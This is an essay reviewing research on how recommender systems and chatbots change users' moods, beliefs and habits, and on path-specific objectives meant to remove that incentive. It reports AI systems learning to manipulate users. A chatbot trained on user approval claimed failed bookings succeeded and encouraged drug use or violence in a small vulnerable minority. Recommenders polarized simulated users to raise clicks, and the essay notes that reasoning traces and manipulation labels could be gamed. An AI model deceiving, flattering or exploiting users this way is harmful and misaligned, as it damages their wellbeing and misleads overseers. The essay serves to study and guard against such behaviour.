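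In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions to maximize long-term engagement. They distinguish a system that could learn to do this from one that has learned it. By their test, a system has learned to exploit user tampering if its policy differs in any situation from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

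Their simulated recommender offers each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Posts from the opposing side make a partisan user more likely to click on her own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side she was on, the second quarter mostly showing her the other side's posts, and the second half showing her posts from her own side, which she was now more likely to click on.

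A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. At a 40% click rate, thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to take her to the limit, they would bring about one click and the remaining 22 left-wing posts would bring between 16 and 17, for a total of about 17 to 18. The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already liked because its posts could not polarize them.

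In the actual simulation, the gain from tampering was much smaller. A crude policy that recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar reward. Still, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that repeated training kept arriving at the tampering policy. The comparison is imperfect because the random phase also showed people some opposing posts, but it suggests that a company might give up little by avoiding tampering.

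The simulations make different assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. Suppose a recommender shows a right-wing article to a left-wing reader. She becomes more interested in right-wing articles under Krueger and colleagues' rules, but more interested in left-wing ones under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rules. Each recommender found a strategy that suited its simulated audience. This is good evidence that a learning system can find a way to change people if one exists, but little evidence of which ways exist outside the simulation.

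### Experiments on real feeds

Studies of real users have mostly measured anger and political opinion. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X) would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

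The engagement ranking showed people angrier tweets than the chronological feed did (by 0.47 standard deviations), and it made them angrier themselves (by 0.27) and more negative about their political opponents (by 0.17). Participants said they slightly preferred its tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so it was increasing their time there partly by showing them political posts that they said they would rather not see.

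The obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want, but people can sincerely ask for a feed that makes them less fair to others. Milli and colleagues simulated this remedy by taking each participant's ten best-rated tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. With so few tweets to choose from, there may have been hardly any civil ones from opponents.

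Participants gave those ratings right after reading each tweet. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, followed 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes a browser extension that reordered each person's feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more flagged posts for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

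A week with fewer such posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and a week with more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. During the week, anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but neither effect was detectable in the survey afterwards. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a feed can evidently change how people feel about the other party without their noticing.

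In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed. The researchers found no effect on well-being, party identification or hostility between parties.

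Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions, although about three times as many people were in that part of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists and that users kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which is a likely reason for the difference. The two groups may also have differed to begin with, because the algorithmic feed was the default and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one.

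This result weakens the claim that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had no political effect, which people often infer from earlier experiments. Political attitudes did not change when researchers switched the algorithms off during the 2020 election, but if an algorithm has already changed whom someone follows, turning it off doesn't restore her earlier feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their chronological tweets, since the ranking had probably influenced which accounts their participants followed.

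The conflicting findings on hostility between parties are harder to explain. Piccardi and colleagues directly changed the number of hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues switched a whole algorithm, which changes many things at once. In its summary of the 2026 study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identity, which may take more than a few weeks to shift.

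### Habits and hours

Researchers can better measure habit and lost time by paying people to leave a service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They reported somewhat higher well-being and knew less about the news. After the payments stopped, they still used Facebook less than the control group did, which suggests that habit explained part of their earlier use.

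A recommender is unlikely to detect the harm from lost sleep. Someone who goes to bed at half past eleven instead of eleven, and still gets up at seven, starts the day with a sleep pressure of about 0.11 instead of 0.09, according to the standard equations. She will hardly notice the difference after one night and will probably open the app again the next evening. If she keeps going to bed late for weeks, her sleep debt can grow while her viewing figures look excellent. The experiments on X measured moods and opinions, so they don't show how much sleep people lose to a feed.

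Regulators have begun to attribute these harms to product design. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the EU's Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time minors spent on the app at night. The finding is not final, and TikTok can reply to it. The Commission needed to show only that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk, not that the recommender had learned to keep children awake.

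### What people click and what they endorse

Even a system designed to serve its users would have to infer what they want from their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is. Someone who watches clips until one in the morning may love them or may wish she could stop, and the records would be the same either way. The developer therefore has to make an assumption that doesn't come from the records, and most recommenders are in effect designed as if she loves the clips.

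Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what it would take for the user to correct this assumption herself. In his model, a reflective part of her decides whether to start on an item and an impulsive part determines how long she stays. The algorithm maximizes the time. For an item s, let 1/α(s) be the expected time she spends once she has started. If a is tempting and b is what she really values, she can steer the algorithm away from a only by accepting it with a probability below

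α(a) / α(b).

Suppose a tempting video holds her for 20 minutes and a useful one for 5. The ratio is then (1/20) / (1/5), or one quarter, so she has to refuse more than three quarters of the tempting videos. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little enjoyment now, and the better recommendations come only later. Shirali proves that users can train the algorithm if they look further ahead than a critical horizon. For other users, the outcome follows the algorithm's objective instead of their own.

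The burden becomes much smaller if the user can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else. The click works because it comes from the reflective part of her, unlike the length of a session. The model assumes that the algorithm can interpret such signals perfectly and that people's interests stay fixed during a session, so it leaves out changes in taste. The model still helps explain why autoplay matters. In one of Shirali's examples, a listener chooses a song and the service plays more songs until she stops it. Her reflective part chooses only the first song, and her impulsive part controls the next hour. Without autoplay, she would have to choose again after each song.

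Some services suggest a break after a long session. This is also a way of changing the person, but it is meant to reduce the viewing time that the rest of the system is built to increase. Its effect depends largely on how the company tests it. If designers try ten versions and keep the one that reduces viewing least, they will end up with one that people dismiss without reading. The Commission similarly complained that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and created little friction. It suggested effective breaks, including at night.

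A break reminder is a better source of information if the system acts on the user's response. When the woman with the report chooses at six in the evening to stop watching at eleven, the system gets information that it can't get from her viewing at midnight. It could use her choice in its ranking, for instance by not saving its most gripping videos for 10:55. If it instead gets better at persuading her to extend the limit, the break reminder becomes another prompt optimized to keep her watching.

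### Effects that nobody aimed at

A serious objection to using these studies as evidence that optimization favours changing people is that none of them shows a system learning to change real users. Systems in the simulations learned to change their users because doing so increased their reward, but those users were artificial. The field experiments show only that feeds change what real users do and feel. X's algorithm, for example, may promote conservative activists because their posts attract clicks, or because of choices made by the platform's staff or owner. Neither explanation requires the system to have learned that conservative users are more profitable.

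Some evidence even suggests that a recommender that learned from engagement would have been unlikely to learn to make people feel colder towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues' preprint reports no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes when hostile posts became rarer or more common. Political posts did get more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement-based ranking might therefore spread hostility because it favours political posts, about a third of which were hostile in these feeds.

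Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, showing that a recommender has learned to change its users' tastes would require the platform to compare it with one trained the same way, except that changes in users could not raise its reward. The platform could approximate this by training a second version on predictions of what each user would have clicked before she first used the system. Outsiders with a browser extension cannot make this comparison. Clickbait shows that a recommender can learn to exploit an impulse, which is a weaker effect than creating a taste.

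An effect matters whether or not it was the aim. A man who sleeps an hour less, or comes to despise his neighbours, is just as badly off if the change did not serve the algorithm's objective. Averages can also hide harm, as in the insomnia studies. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no difference for the rest.

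This reply seems right about the harm, but the distinction still matters for the remedy. If a feed makes people angry as a by-product, moving certain posts down may be enough, because the system has no incentive to replace them. If the system is rewarded for the anger, it will tend to find other posts that have the same effect. Removing that incentive would address the second problem but not the first. Krueger and colleagues note that, even under their own approach, a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident.

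## Conversation that moves mood and belief

A recommender chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new message for one person and adjust it after each of her replies. If its reward depends on her, it can raise that reward by changing how she feels, what she believes or what she will accept. The assistant in the report example could also convince the woman that nobody reads the references, besides sending anxious messages or praising a thinner report.

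A good friend might tell her the same thing, and might be right. Whether a chatbot is wrong to change someone's mind depends on how it does so and what happens to that person afterwards.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A Google DeepMind team, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal and lets the person think it over. Manipulation deliberately gets around her ability to reason, or weakens it. Deception is the kind of manipulation that causes false beliefs on purpose. Coercion takes options away by force, and nudging changes how the options are arranged. An assistant could get the woman to work tonight in any of these ways:

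- rational persuasion: show her that the remaining sections will take nine hours and that she has ten free hours before Friday
- manipulation without a lie: mention her colleagues' disappointment whenever she pauses
- deception: tell her that the deadline has moved to Thursday
- coercion: lock her other apps until she has written 500 words
- nudging: have the draft open on her screen when she sits down

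The first of these can turn into something worse even if everything the assistant says is true. If the assistant mentions only the facts that favour working tonight, and conceals why it chose them, it is no longer open about its goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) makes this concealment central, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. The anxious messages are a borderline case under that definition, because the woman knows the objective and only the method is hidden from her.

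Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always harms the process, because it disregards the person's own reasoning, even if she ends up no worse off. It harms the outcome only if it works and the change is bad for her. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Either kind of harm can occur without the other. Making the woman feel guilty might get her to finish a good report and sleep well afterwards, while an honest argument for working tonight might leave her too tired to drive.

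### Training on users' approval

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would learn from such feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models that also rated its replies. After each round, they trained it to give more replies like those the simulated users approved of and fewer like those they disapproved of.

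In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Because users reacted badly to hearing about the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the person really wanted to travel in such weather. Like the talk of a thinner report, the second tactic gets the user to want less when the system cannot deliver what she asked for. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

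Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users vulnerable, using background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A model rewarded for user approval gains from exploiting any group it can recognize, even a small minority. If 98 users in 100 approve only of honest advice and the other two approve only of encouragement, honest advice for everyone gets 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the groups apart can give each the response it approves of and get all 100. Someone who samples its conversations at random will mostly see good advice.

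The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to change the behaviour, although it improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump behaved similarly when its owner ruled out explosions.

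When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, but it could reassure a developer who reads it.

The users were all simulated, and their descriptions made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to spot, though the effect persisted when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Training was unstable when the model had to plan over as many as ten exchanges, so the results come from horizons of one or two. They show that a standard training method can find this strategy even with a short horizon, but not how many real users would reward it.

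*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) has since reported on real ratings from a chatbot in production. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that neither prediction was safe to optimize directly. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people were exchanging thanks and good wishes, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter. Users also often left clarifying questions unrated and then rewarded the final answer, so the ratings favour long replies over questions. The developers now use the predictions only as extra scores when they rank candidate replies.

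The unrated questions deserve more attention than the flattery. An assistant that is unsure whether the woman would mind losing her evenings ought to ask her, but training on thumbs-up ratings would teach it not to.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a secret goal, such as promoting one of two investments, and instructions not to invent facts or deceive. Others talked to a version that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to an AI.

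In the health experiments, participants believed they were testing a health platform. Each chose sleep, digestion or inflammation as a topic and read about two fictitious supplements. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other took over an hour to work and had few side effects. Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale, talked to the model or read the cards, and rated it again. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement.

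| Health outcome | Cards | Model with a secret goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already favoured the promoted supplement or were neutral, and moved at least halfway to full support | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Favoured the other supplement, and switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model instructed to manipulate won over more opponents than the cards did, but this barely showed in what people were willing to pay for. The model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. In finance, by contrast, 35% of opponents switched after reading the cards and 65% after talking to the manipulative model.

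The experiments don't establish that people are hard to manipulate about their health. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its script. All three groups got one-sided information, so the experiments measure only what a chatbot adds to information that is already biased, and the full effect of the conversation may be larger.

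The researchers then used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not, but the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the model's direction, while blaming another group or casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant was associated with more.

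These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The judge was also unreliable on difficult examples, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. But the pattern suggests that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to tell whether a chatbot is changing people's minds. A system that learned from results might stop using guilt because it works badly, and its messages would then look less manipulative while having more influence.

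Facts may persuade people more than guilt does. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies affected persuasion more than the model's size or how much it tailored the replies to the person. They also cite other research that found a larger benefit from tailoring, possibly because the researchers tailored their messages differently.

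This is encouraging if it means that people respond to evidence. But a reply can be full of factual claims without being accurate or balanced, and few people will check a dozen claims in the middle of a chat. Rewarding a model for changing minds encourages it to add claims much more than to make sure they are true. Even if every claim is true, the model can choose them to suit its goal. The woman's assistant could probably raise its rating more with ten true reasons why a short report is fine than with any amount of flattery.

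### Advice that people follow

Participants in those experiments had only small bonuses at stake. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on people's own problems. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks. They recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

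The first figure is less striking next to the second, since most people followed a chatbot's suggestions even about hobbies. It is also self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Developers should worry more that people were not much more careful when the matter was serious. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still reported following the advice.

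The advice made no lasting difference to well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, by 0.09 on the researchers' combined scale, but this difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who did not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, possibly because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

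None of this shows that the advice was bad, since someone may get a better job without scoring higher on a well-being questionnaire two weeks later. A safety filter checked every reply before participants saw it, and the researchers estimate that without the filter, just under 1% of participants would have received something potentially harmful.

The trial does show how a reward based on mood could go wrong. An assistant that learned from how people felt right after a conversation would have found that talking about hobbies scored better than talking about problems. It could raise its reward by changing the subject whenever the woman mentioned her report.

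Flattery may also make advice easier to accept. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between overall sycophancy and following the advice, but in an exploratory analysis people were more likely to follow it when the model flattered them or sought their approval. This finding needs a proper test because the researchers examined these components only after seeing the overall result. Smith and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic chatbots reinforced what users already thought, and warn that training on people's preferences can reward this behavior and make users more dependent on the advice. If someone is deciding whether to apologize after an argument, an assistant that always takes her side may be pleasant to talk to but contribute to her losing a friend.

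Flattery and guilt can also keep a conversation going. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists steering users towards prolonged or repeated interaction as one of the "dark patterns" of chatbots, meaning designs that work against the user. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots have used guilt, fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy. Guilt was associated with less persuasion in the Google DeepMind experiments, but it may be better suited to making someone stay for another ten minutes than to changing her view of a policy.

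### Wanting it more and liking it less

A warm personality can have a similar effect even when no single message looks manipulative. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the relationship-seeking behavior of Llama-3.1-70B in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with friendliness, simulated emotion and talk about itself, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

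In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end they were almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

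The researchers describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern, and the researchers estimate that one more person developed it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. That estimate is based on only four weeks of trends, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so the pattern is at most an early sign of dependence. Participants grew more attached to the chatbot, but the warm versions did not measurably improve their emotional health or social connection.

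Kirk and colleagues note that developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. A developer who used such ratings here would have chosen a warm model because of a difference that mostly disappeared within a month. Their result gives some experimental support to the idea of social reward hacking, in that training can produce attachment even when that isn't the goal of the training.

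In a much larger experiment, daily conversation with AI left people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group also became less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, and those in the AI group found their conversations pleasant. If developers had asked them to rate the conversations, the ratings would not have revealed the problem.

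A study with so many participants can detect effects too small for any one person to notice, so the consistent direction of the results does not show that the harm was large. The participants also talked to AI because researchers asked them to, and people who choose to do so may respond differently.

The comparison group probably explains part of the difference from the British trial. Everyone in that trial's main comparison talked to a chatbot, so if talking to any chatbot takes time away from friends, the warm and cold versions would both have this effect and comparing them would not reveal it. The French control group was not assigned to talk to one. However, people who discussed politics with the chatbot for a month ended up in slightly better emotional health than those who had a single conversation, which counts against this explanation, though the researchers did not assign people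 to these two groups at random. The subject of the conversation may also matter. One of the French researchers told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to call someone or go out.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a smaller trial in which students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting a first-year student they did not know, or writing a one-sentence journal. The chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but only the students who texted another person became less lonely.

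### When talking helps

But there is good evidence that chatbots can reduce loneliness, especially over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found this effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People who talked to the friendly version every day for a week also felt less lonely.

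These results need not contradict the French ones, because someone can feel less lonely after each conversation and still see fewer people over a month. Chatting may also take away more time with other people from a student who stays in and misses a party than from someone who rarely has visitors. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, such a decline could have other causes, but it is plausible that these adults had less time with other people for the chatbot to displace.

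*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots seemed to deepen their loneliness. The researchers did not assign people to use a chatbot, so other changes in their lives may explain some of this.

People also go to therapy to change what they feel and believe. Luettgau and colleagues describe an active field of research on chatbots built to treat depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but say researchers do not yet agree on how well these work over the long term. Their trial and the one by Kirk and colleagues both tested ordinary chatbots, so neither is evidence against purpose-built treatments. The insomnia programmes described earlier show that software can deliver a demanding psychological treatment and that patients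 can benefit from it.

Treatment also differs from the conversations that users rate highly. A therapist who asks a patient to face something frightening may leave her feeling worse that afternoon. Fine-tuning a therapy chatbot on ratings from the end of each session could reward it for skipping the difficult parts, and the patients who most wanted to avoid those parts might give it the best scores. A fair trial of such a chatbot would measure symptoms months later, compare the chatbot with human therapy or a waiting list, and record whether patients had more or less contact with other people.

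### Telling people about the influence

If manipulation works partly because people do not notice it, pointing it out should weaken it. Smith and colleagues tested this with 488 American adults who asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful view, such as favouring high-risk financial decisions, without admitting it.

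About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden motive it might serve.

Without the interface, people moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it. People who had the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0) and were less willing to act on its advice. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, even though the chatbot had swayed people without the interface much more.

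This is strong evidence that a warning during the conversation can help, at least for the next few minutes. The interface combined a general warning, labels for the tactics and an account of the hidden motive, so we can't tell how much disclosing the aim contributed. The researchers chose topics on which an earlier study had found large effects, and they did not check whether the protection lasted. Timing seems to matter, because when the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim after the experiment, participants who had seen the labels during the conversation still rated its advice lower than those who had just found out.

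DISARM also had the advantage of displaying a record of the tactic and hidden motive that the chatbot had to choose before each reply. An app that a user installs to watch someone else's chatbot would have only the text. Smith and colleagues found it hard to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs.

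Even a cooperative developer could not simply display the chatbot's own record of its motives. The reasoning written by the models that Williams and colleagues trained described encouraging drug use as being for the user's benefit. A vulnerable man shown such reasoning would have read that the chatbot was looking after him. If the labels reduced the chatbot's reward and it had any influence over their wording, dull or reassuring labels would earn it more reward. It would be safer to have the labels written by a separate program whose reward does not depend on the conversation's result.

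Participants who saw the labels knew about the manipulation, but they still went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. They had to send at least seven messages, so they could not leave straight away, which would have been the most sensible response. The woman with the report could not easily leave either, because the assistant that keeps her anxious also formats her references. With a label, she would know what the messages are for, but the assistant would still gain from sending them.

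## Removing the incentive to use the person

Designers could also change the reward so that the assistant gains nothing by making the woman anxious. They could subtract points for her anxiety, but then somebody would have to decide how many hours of work a given amount of worry is worth, and do the same for her sleep, her friendships and her standards. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require these comparisons. The designers specify only which parts of the person the system may not use as a means, and the system scores each action as if it could not affect those parts.

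### What makes a state delicate

A state is any part of the world that can change, such as a person's mood. Farquhar and colleagues call a state delicate when it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily do harm. They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its recommender should produce, and a system that tried to change beliefs could do a lot of damage.

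They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- There may be no acceptable ranking of its possible values, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be too unsure of it to write it down.
- The system may be able to tamper with the reward itself, for instance by altering the program that computes it.
- The law may forbid the influence, as with attempts to move a market price.
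- An institution may work better if some of its members ignore certain consequences, as when judges apply the law without regard to politics.

There is no agreement on how often the woman should see her friends. A little worry before a deadline may help her, but nobody could say how much.

The method protects people only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They also give the example of a program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work. Few users will erase their work by accident, but someone who wants to destroy it still can.

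They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are used to influences from many directions. The experiments on X give some reason to doubt this, since the platform's algorithm changed some users' opinions even though there is no evidence that it was aiming to.

### Building the objective

A path-specific objective starts from a causal influence diagram and deletes the arrows that lead from the system's actions into the delicate state, such as the one from the assistant's messages to the woman's anxiety. It then scores the actions in the diagram that remains. Write U for the total reward, a for an action and Z for the delicate state. The procedure has four steps:

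- Choose a default action ā, such as doing nothing, and assume a policy for the system's later actions.
- Estimate Z_ā, the course that the delicate state would take after the default action.
- For each available action a, predict the reward if the rest of the world responds to a while the delicate state follows Z_ā.
- Take the action with the highest predicted reward.

The score of an action is then

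E[U(a, Z_ā)],

whereas an ordinary optimizer maximizes E[U(a, Z_a)], in which the delicate state responds to the action. Z_ā stays the same whichever action the system considers, so no action can score higher by changing the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has no instrumental control incentive on it.

They offer three ways to estimate Z_ā. A policy baseline simulates what would happen under a trustworthy policy, such as an assistant that only ever formats references. A state baseline uses a rule about how the state normally changes, for example that worry grows as a deadline approaches. A fixed state assumes nothing changes from now on. They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a good simulation of the person.

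The choice affects how well the assistant plans. Suppose the woman is calm on Monday but would naturally be worried enough by Thursday to work two extra hours. If the assistant plans with her state fixed at Monday's level, it leaves out those two hours and expects a larger shortfall than she will have, though it still has no reason to alarm her. Estimating how her worry would naturally change avoids this error, but the estimate must not depend on the assistant's own actions, even indirectly. If the developers kept re-estimating her usual level of worry from weeks in which the assistant was sending anxious messages, the messages would raise the estimate and the incentive to alarm her would return.

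### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short way.

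An ordinary optimizer barges, takes the short way and scores 10. Under a path-specific objective with a fixed state, the agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, whatever it does. Barging and then taking the short way therefore scores 0, so the agent goes the long way and scores 1. A penalty of 11 for barging would have the same effect, since 10 − 11 is less than 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but they intend their method for cases where designers cannot work out the right penalty.

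If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, which is now open and scores 10. It does this because it bases each decision on the actual state of the world. To show this, the researchers gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally barged by accident and then took the short way on purpose, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases.

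But the agent also has no reason to help the person out of the river. Removing the incentive to use a state also removes the incentive to improve it. If the woman is already anxious on Wednesday, the assistant can plan around the longer hours she is working, and it gains nothing by calming her down. It treats any harm it did by accident on Tuesday as part of Wednesday's starting point.

### Where the line falls in the report example

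The default action here is to do nothing. The table shows each lever's score, in hours, under an ordinary reward and under three versions of the path-specific objective.

| Lever | Ordinary reward | Sleep, mood and engagements all delicate | Bedtime usable | Bedtime, hours of sleep and caffeine usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and references | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Earlier bedtime | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
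| Less sleep, timed caffeine | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Declined engagements | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anxious messages | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

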